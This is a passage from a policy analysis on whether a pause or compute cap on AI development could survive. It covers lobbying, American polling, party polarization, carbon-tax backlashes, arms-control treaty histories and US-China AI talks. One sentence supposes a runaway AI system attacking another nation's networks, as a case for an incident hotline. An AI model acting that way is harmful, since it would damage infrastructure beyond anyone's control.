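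Rules can also keep small competitors out. A compliance office costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $100 million. Vice President JD Vance suspects the big developers of wanting this. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when their executives warned about AI's dangers in September 2026, he said their requests for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". A rule can therefore lose some of the Republican votes it needs because the industry supports it.

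This support lasts only while the rule favors the company. It would fade if foreign rivals outside the rule took customers, or if a harsher law no longer seemed likely. The leading company would probably be the first to stop supporting a compute cap. In Plan A, companies in many countries catch up with the leaders under the shared limit, so each extra year does the most harm to whichever company was ahead at the start. Support lasts longer when a rule creates a market for companies' products, as limits on ozone-damaging gases did for chemical makers once they had substitutes. A freeze on training would create some auditors and makers of monitoring devices, but they would be tiny compared with the companies they monitored.

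Barnett lists the influence of AI companies as one way governments could lose the option of restraint. He considers that influence reversible but progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, so giving in to lobbying for even two years could do lasting damage.

### Money in 2028 and after

Transformer's December 2026 series, *2028: The AI Election*, predicts that AI money will play a huge part in the next presidential race. Leading the Future says it is committed for several election cycles, and Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a more partisan plan. That would be bad for restraint, because a rule that one party's donors are paying to repeal is at risk whenever the administration changes. Meanwhile, Anthropic is setting up a "presidential engagement" program to advise candidates of both parties (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort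 to advise candidates*).

Hashim and Irwin also argue that voters want AI regulation so strongly that no amount of PAC money can overcome that demand. That was a fair reading of public opinion in 2026, after months of alarming incidents. In 2025, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* described a public that told pollsters it supported AI safety rules but ranked them far below other concerns. If voters' priorities can change that much in about a year, they can change back during an eleven-year deal.

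The sums spent in 2026 are also a poor guide to what companies would spend against a pause, because most of the rules at stake that year concerned testing, disclosure and which level of government should regulate, while a pause would threaten the return on the technology companies' data centers. The five biggest builders spend $180 million about every two hours at the 2026 rate of investment.

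## Public opinion, party conflict and backlash

Many Americans have turned against AI, which gives governments a reason to adopt restraint. A backlash against restraint would come later, once a pause or a compute cap caused people losses. No government has yet imposed an AI rule burdensome enough to provoke one. The nearest precedents are carbon prices in Australia, France and Canada, which governments froze or abolished after a voter backlash.

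So far the backlash against AI has centered on data centers. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 ballot measures on them, and all but one went against the industry, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Most of these voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and land, and few about superintelligence. They could still help pass an AI pause, because it would cancel some of the construction they object to. Many of them would then have what they wanted and might lose interest in keeping the pause.

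### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls. The last three columns of the table give the share of respondents who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | Question, in brief | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
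| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | – | – |

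The share of respondents who said AI was moving too fast ranged from 55% to 77% across the polls, and it included a majority of Republicans in three of the four polls with party figures.

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In national polls taken within ten days of each other, 12% told CBS that companies should stop, against 30% for Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac described stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and gives a reason, while CBS offered no reason and no end date. A government defending a pause in its sixth year would be defending something closer to what CBS described.

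General unease about AI has been steady since 2023. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Majority support for a pause predates the alarming incidents of 2026. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, 67% of adults supported a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Some other measures are less steady. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly 40% now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years in which attitudes had improved.

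### How much people would give up

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote in an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, and that 3% of voters called AI the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. In a May and June poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put it among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of the people who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above it.

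AI's importance to voters is rising from this low base. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Hashim and colleagues add that a small group of voters who care intensely about an issue can matter, as they have on gun safety and abortion. It is unclear whether such a group would still care enough in 2032 to help sustain a pause.

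People also favor caution when a pollster mentions a vague cost. In May 2025, 77% of respondents wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). But the other option was to go fast and make mistakes, which few people would choose on any topic.

None of the polls in the table attached a price to slowing AI, and support would probably be lower if it raised household bills. In one poll, 37% supported a new data center nearby, but support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. If $5 a month reduced support for a slowdown by the same proportion, the 55% in the CBS poll would fall to 34%. This is only a rough guide, because some people may care more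 about AI's dangers than about a local building project. At present, though, people associate higher bills with building AI, so their dislike of paying more favors restraint.

The effect of mentioning China in a poll depends on how the question is worded. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. In September 2026, Politico asked whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents split, although 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Opponents of a pause would certainly talk about falling behind, because it sounds like a loss, while staying ahead sounds optional.

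*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. A pause that China also observed would satisfy both groups. If China abandoned the pause, or Americans suspected it of cheating, the more divided Politico result would be more relevant.

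### When a policy satisfies its own supporters

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared voters to the device that turns off the heating once a room is warm enough. His model is a subtraction:

**demand for more of a policy = the amount people want − the amount they have**

Public opinion can turn against AI restraint even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, the public wants restraint at level 6 and the government provides level 1. Large majorities tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. The government then imposes a strict pause, at level 9, and majorities say the rules have gone too far. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion about spending on defense and social programs, where public demand for more fell after spending rose.

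The 64% who answered "too fast" were comparing the current pace with the pace they want, so the figure is weak evidence of how much restraint they want. The CBS poll is a better measure. Only 12% wanted companies to stop, so a complete stop would leave 87% wanting more development than the law allowed. A slowdown would leave 44% wanting more and 12% wanting less. Wlezien's model therefore predicts that by the third year of a full pause, a majority would want it loosened and a candidate would gain by promising to loosen it. A moderate slowdown might keep majority support.

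Australia offers some evidence about costly policies. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, regularly asks Australians whether global warming needs action now even at significant cost. Agreement fell from 68% in 2006 to 36% in 2012, the year the country's carbon price began. It recovered to 45% by 2014, when Parliament repealed the price, and to about 60% by 2019. The recovery fits the model well. But most of the fall came before anyone had paid the carbon price, so the financial crisis and party fights over the plan must explain much of it.

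The model assumes that people notice the policy and that the amount of it they want stays fixed. A second AI scare in year three would raise that amount. Many voters might also barely notice a freeze on training if their existing chatbots kept working.

### When attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described how public attention to an issue rises and falls. At first a problem exists and only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe that the country can solve the problem if it tries. Next they learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes it. Interest fades as some people grow discouraged and others bored, and a new issue takes its place. The problem then gets less attention than at its peak but more than at the start, and any agencies created during the alarm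 usually keep operating.

Politicians' interest in AI safety has already risen and fallen once. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and by early 2025 the series had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, attributes the change to new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry. She advises advocates to draft policies while interest is low, so they are ready when an incident revives it. That is sensible advice for getting a rule adopted, but a pause also has to last through the periods when interest is low.

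Downs's account suggests that the public would be paying little attention to an AI restraint by its third year. Most people would still tell pollsters they approved of it, but few would object as companies won exemptions, so it would probably weaken. Low attention would also protect the restraint from open repeal, because candidates gain little by attacking a rule that voters have forgotten.

Wlezien's model and Downs's cycle predict that a pause would end differently. Which is more accurate probably depends on how visible the pause's costs are, since people react against a policy if they feel its costs every month and otherwise forget about it. AI might not fade from public attention as completely as issues do in Downs's cycle, because it also affects jobs and schools, which people see daily.

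### Whether AI has become a party issue

Voters unhappy with a policy can get it repealed much more easily if a major party takes their side. *Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson 1989) traced how race came to divide the American parties. Party leaders first took clearly different positions, then people who follow politics closely adopted their own party's view, and the wider public slowly followed. *Follow the Leader?* (Lenz 2012) found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policies. Opinion on climate change followed this pattern. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 about four in ten Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said so.

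Party leaders have moved apart on AI, though neither party is united. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and argued that AI companies could slow down without Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump called warnings about AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. But Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said that AI development must slow down, and Senator Josh Hawley began investigating AI's existential risk. Senate Republican leader John Thune worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill requiring companies to test for and report catastrophic risks.

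Democrats agree that the matter is urgent but differ on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a bipartisan committee with the power to subpoena witnesses.

Voters seem to have started following their leaders. At the beginning of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In October the figures were 82% and 59%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. Between the two polls, the heads of the main AI companies called for a slower pace and Trump attacked the idea. The October poll covered registered voters and the June poll all adults, which could explain part of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because other polls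 also suggest that the gap widened, from 10 points in a Fox poll in January to 22 in an AP-NORC poll and 27 in a CBS poll in September.

Fear of AI itself has not split the parties in this way. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The parties differ more over regulation. Early in 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

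Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 23% trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that voters in a *Times*/Siena poll a few weeks earlier preferred Republicans on the issue by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error.

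A costly restraint would probably split the parties faster. Leicht argues that Congress can pass cheap measures quietly with votes from both parties, but that an expensive one tempts one party to campaign against it publicly. A split could greatly affect whether a deal lasts. The earlier worked example assumed that the other party had an even chance of winning each election and a 60% chance of leaving the deal if it won, so the deal had a 49% chance of surviving two elections. If opposition became part of that party's identity and its chance of leaving rose to 90%, the deal's chance of surviving both elections would fall to 30%. If the parties stayed close and the chance of leaving fell to 20%, the deal's chance of survival would be 81%.

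### Carbon prices in Australia, France and Canada

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel or factory emits. Economists like it because it lets people find the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it also makes the cost visible to voters.

| | Price per tonne | Cost to households | How it ended | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2012–2014 | A$23 at the start | About A$9.90 a week on average | Opposition won the 2013 election promising repeal | Household tax cuts; a smaller renewable energy target |
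| France, 2018 | €44.60, due to rise to €55 in January 2019 | Another 6.5 cents on a liter of diesel | Mass protests | The existing tax, frozen at €44.60 |
| Canada, 2019–2025 | C$20 at the start, C$80 by 2024 | 17.6 cents on a liter of gasoline in 2024 | A new prime minister from the same party set it to zero | Carbon pricing for heavy industry |

Before the 2010 election, Australia's Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised that no government she led would introduce a carbon tax. Her government then charged a few hundred large companies, not households, a price on carbon, and expected them to pass the cost on in electricity bills. It also gave households an average of A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and higher benefits, slightly more than the expected cost. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, still promised to "axe the tax". His side won in September 2013 and repealed the carbon price the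 following July, but voters kept the tax cuts.

France's planned fuel tax rise would have added about €3 to the cost of filling a 50-liter diesel tank. Diesel prices had already risen by about a fifth over the year, mostly because of the price of oil. President Emmanuel Macron's government had also just replaced the wealth tax with a narrower one. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and canceled it a day later, without an election, but kept the existing tax.

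Canada designed its consumer carbon charge to avoid this. The federal government returned about 90% of the money directly to households, and a family of four in Ontario was due C$1,120 in 2024–25. But *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022), which used a multi-year survey, found that many Canadians didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did not increase their support, and may have reduced it among Conservatives.

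Canada weakened its consumer carbon charge before abandoning it. In October 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau exempted home heating oil for three years, and provinces that heat mostly with gas immediately asked for the same treatment. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned on the same slogan as Abbott. On his first day as prime minister, in March 2025, Mark Carney ordered the charge cut to zero, and his Liberals won the election six weeks later. A party can evidently abandon its own policy to take an issue away from its opponents, so electing a successor from the president's own party doesn't guarantee that a policy will last either.

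Drivers see fuel prices on large signs every day, and Canada's fuel charge rose every April, which gave opponents a date to organize around. People could also blame the charge for price increases it had little to do with. The compensation was much harder to notice because it came through lower income tax or a bank deposit every three months. Canada's industrial carbon price also costs money, but firms pay it and it doesn't appear on household bills.

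### What an AI restraint would cost in public

A freeze on training most resembles Canada's industrial carbon price. People would keep the models they have and wouldn't be billed for the ones companies hadn't built. A freeze would also need no yearly increase, because a fixed limit holds companies back further each year without any announcement. A movement like the yellow vests is therefore unlikely, and lobbying and neglect are the more probable threats.

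Other kinds of restraint would be easier to campaign against. Switching off existing models would cut off every customer on the same day, as the Commerce Department's order did to users of Fable 5 in June. A cap with tradable permits, as in Plan A, could raise the price of using AI, and a company could print the cost of the permits on each invoice. Plan A would pay people a dividend from the proceeds, but Canada's experience suggests that such payments win less support than their size would imply. However, Plan A's dividend would be most people's main income, so it would be much harder to overlook than Canada's C$1,120 a year.

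Even a freeze would have some drawbacks that the public could see. If a country outside the deal released a better model, Americans could compare it with their own. Savers would see share prices fall in their retirement accounts. An advertisement about a single patient whose doctors blamed the freeze for a missing treatment would be more effective than any estimate of lost growth.

Opponents can campaign on a policy's predicted costs even if households never get a bill for it. During Australia's carbon pricing debate, Senator Barnaby Joyce warned of roasts costing A$100, which never happened. Opponents of AI restraint could easily campaign on the earlier estimate that a five-year freeze could cost about $18,000 per household.

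## Security crises and arms control agreements

Australia, France and Canada gave up on higher carbon prices because voters resented paying them. Governments usually leave arms control agreements, by contrast, because they have come to fear another country and the weapon they promised not to have looks useful again. But fear can also produce an agreement, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

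Arms control agreements are the closest precedent for rival powers jointly restraining a technology. Finke compares a cap on AI training to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which also covered technology that did not exist yet and required each side to give up a possible advantage over the other.

### Agreements that ended

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each keep five tons of battleships for every three that Japan kept, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan's government accepted the lower figure because American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by much more than five to three. Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as an insult, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan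 demanded equality, the others refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that the treaty would end two years later. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, and Japan never came close to equality.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a token defense against each other's long-range missiles, because each feared that a rival with a good shield might be tempted to strike first. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried more about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, but the treaty barred them from defending the whole country against these. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, and the United States left the following June.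 The attackers had not used missiles, and Bush had campaigned for missile defense in 2000, so the crisis probably just made it easier for him to do what he already wanted. Russia reacted mildly and signed a new treaty with Bush on warhead numbers that same year. Much of the harm from leaving came in 2018, under a different American president, when Vladimir Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defenses and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

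The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. China had never signed the treaty, and its large force of such missiles worried American commanders in the Pacific. President Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and the United States tested a missile with a previously banned range 16 days later. It had started research in 2017, which the treaty allowed. In 2024 the US Army took launchers for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

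New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but his government promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to those limits for another year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments had signed no agreement when the treaty expired in February 2026.

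The war in Ukraine ended inspections under New START years before the treaty's limits expired. Losing inspections early would be worse for an AI agreement, because satellites can still count missile silos and submarines after inspectors leave, but they can't show whether a data center is training a forbidden model.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, in 1985. In 1993, when international inspectors asked to see suspicious sites, it announced that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. The next year it froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was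 leaving the treaty, claiming that only one day of notice remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006. By then the United States had named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" and invaded Iraq, another member, so North Korea's leaders had some reason to think a bomb would protect them.

The most recent withdrawals are from the 1997 convention banning antipersonnel landmines. More than 160 countries had joined, but Russia never did, and it laid mines across much of Ukraine after 2022. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, and Finland soon followed. All five countries had left by the end of February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and its parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18. No member of Lithuania's parliament voted against leaving. Parties that disagreed on most other issues agreed on this one,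 so a different election result would not have kept these countries in the convention. Leaving together also made withdrawal less embarrassing for each country.

### Agreements that outlasted expectations

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has about 190 members. They have had many crises since then, but Finke notes that only North Korea has ever used its right to withdraw. South Korea and Taiwan started work on a bomb and stopped under American pressure, partly because they depended on the United States to defend them. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, when the Cold War and its own border wars were over.

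No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 either, though it doesn't require inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, didn't admit the military's role until 1992. Withdrawals are therefore a poor measure of the convention's success, since one of its main members broke it for nearly 20 years. Even so, the United States didn't restart its own program.

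SALT II, unusually, limited both the United States and the Soviet Union without ever taking legal effect. Signed in June 1979, it capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers at a combined 2,400, with a later reduction to 2,250. Six months after the signing, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had campaigned against it and called it "fatally flawed". But he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and in 1985 he retired a missile submarine to stay within its limits. The Soviet Union had missile factories running and could have expanded faster than the United States, so Reagan had good reason to keep limits he disliked. He exceeded the treaty's limits in November 1986, citing Soviet violations, more than seven years after Carter signed it.

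The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then passed a law halting tests for nine months, President Bill Clinton extended the halt, and later presidents kept it, even though the Senate rejected a treaty banning all tests in 1999. The country had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, so a worldwide halt preserved an American advantage. American laboratories also learned to check old warheads with computer simulations and small experiments that set off no nuclear chain reaction.

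On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any such test, said the plans involved no nuclear explosions. The halt on explosive testing therefore continued, but in February 2026 a State Department official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. A president who wanted to resume testing could cite that accusation. The halt now depends mostly on the laboratories' view that they don't need to test.

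### The agreement that came out of the Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island until the Soviet Union agreed to remove them. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke cites this estimate to explain why governments later accepted inspections they would normally have refused.

Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating since 1958 but had stalled over inspections, which they needed because a small underground test is hard to tell from an earthquake. After the crisis, they left underground tests out of the treaty, so they no longer needed inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80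 to 19. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb the following year, but the treaty survived because the superpowers were so far ahead.

The Cuban missile crisis sped up an agreement that diplomats had nearly finished. The crisis also led Washington and Moscow to agree on their first hotline in June 1963, weeks before the test ban. During the crisis, some messages between the leaders had taken around 12 hours to arrive and be decoded.

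### Why some agreements held and others ended

The table compares the agreements on whether both sides still gained from them, how useful the banned thing was, whether something else could replace it, and what the rival was doing. These judgments rely on hindsight, when it is easy to find reasons for an outcome.

| Agreement | Did both sides still gain? | Use of the banned thing | Substitute | Rival's conduct | Result |
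|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, but Japan's navy disagreed | High | Cruisers, aircraft | Mostly complied | Ended after 13 years |
| ABM Treaty | Washington thought not | Moderate | None | Complied by the 1990s | Ended after 30 years |
| INF Treaty | No | High against China | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Russia cheated; China never joined | Ended after 31 years |
| New START | Yes | Low | Other weapons | Armed Russia's enemy | Suspended after 12 years, then expired |
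| NPT, for North Korea | No | High | None it trusted | Threatening | Left |
| Landmine convention, near Russia | No | High | Partial | Never joined | Five left |
| NPT, for most members | Yes | Low, or high but risky | An ally's protection | Mostly complied | Holds |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Low | Nuclear weapons | Soviet Union cheated | Holds, with breaches |
| SALT II | Yes | Low | Better missiles within the cap | Mostly complied | Observed for 7 years |
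| US test halt | Yes | Low | Simulations | Russia and China also stopped | Holds |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Low | Underground tests | Complied | Holds |

The agreements that still hold differ from those that do not mainly in how useful the banned thing is. Every agreement that still holds bans something that most members have little use for or can replace. A rival's conduct matters less than one would expect. No member left the Biological Weapons Convention despite the Soviet Union's extremely serious violations, whereas the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it.

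This also helps explain why crises have such different effects. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines valuable to Finland, and Finland left the mine ban treaty. The same war gave Russia no new use for extra long-range warheads, and Russia promised to keep to New START's numerical limits even after suspending the treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance that the Senate would approve SALT II, but more missiles wouldn't have helped either side there. The Cuban missile crisis made the American and Soviet governments afraid of nuclear war itself, and a limit on testing took little away from either.

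An AI agreement would face most of the conditions that have ended past treaties. Advanced AI would be extremely useful to an army, and nothing else could replace it. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, both of which are true of AI.

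Germ weapons are the more hopeful comparison. President Richard Nixon gave up the American program in 1969 partly because such weapons had "potentially uncontrollable consequences". A weapon that might kill its owner's population isn't very useful. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed the same about superintelligence, they would have much less reason to want it, and a crisis between them would do little to change that. If they thought the danger was exaggerated, or that their own engineers could handle it, superintelligence would look like the most useful weapon ever built, and the first serious crisis would probably end the deal.

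The length of a crisis also matters. Training a frontier model takes months, so a country in a two-week standoff would gain little from breaking a freeze, and it could still use the models it already had. In a war lasting years, like the one in Ukraine, new models could well decide the outcome.

### How much the surviving agreements required

Agreements may survive because they require little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that governments keep most treaties because those treaties ask for little change from what the governments would have done anyway. Several of these cases fit that argument. The United States had destroyed its germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and it carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests after the Partial Test Ban Treaty as before it, nearly all of them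 underground. Most NPT members never had a weapons program to give up.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) accounted for the fact that countries with little interest in a bomb were more likely to join the NPT, and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue one. Some agreements that demanded large sacrifices also lasted a long time. The INF Treaty required the destruction of thousands of working missiles, and it lasted through four more American presidents before the fifth ended it. At the Washington conference, the American secretary of state opened by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, about half of them still under construction.

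Five of the agreements in the table were between major military powers and have ended. Counting New START only until Russia suspended it, they lasted 93 years in total, which is about one ending every 19 years, or roughly 5% a year. That is close to the 6% a year implied by Plan A's estimate of collapse. Four of the five lasted longer than the eleven years that Plan A needs. The rate is too pessimistic for arms control in general because it leaves out agreements that are still in force. It is probably too optimistic for AI, since none of the five restricted a technology that would also have made its owner much richer.

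### Talks between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained at the time that neither country had been about to hand that decision to a machine, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. Although this made the agreement an easy one, it took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

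Official talks on AI safety between the United States and China stopped for about two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). In early 2026, both countries declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain (see Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, on the Chinese position). After Trump visited Beijing in May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the two governments had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails on AI together. He described a "competing tension" between wanting guardrails and wanting to "maintain an advantage" (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026).

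*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks resumed in September 2026, around Xi's state visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed, neither of which limits what either country may build. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a regular AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, but it says "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and promises the next meeting "by" November rather than in November.

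Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Still, the channel resembles the 1963 hotline and is worth having before an accident. It could let one government explain that a runaway AI system's attack on the other's networks was not deliberate, though neither government could use it to verify that explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His description of the agreement changed during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it covered "any military decisions that SI makes", then that it ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation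 should start without human involvement. Under the last version, an army could still let drones choose their own targets in a battle that a general had ordered.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but military decisions do not come up. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military AI. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation.

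A spoken agreement can last, just as SALT II lasted without a Senate vote. But Carter's negotiators had spent years putting SALT II in writing, so each side could count the other's launchers and complain if they exceeded a specific limit. The Shenzhen understanding was only spoken, so nobody could show that either country had broken it, and a later president could drop it without anyone noticing.

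Meanwhile, the economic competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the military understanding, and argued that keeping American companies ahead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

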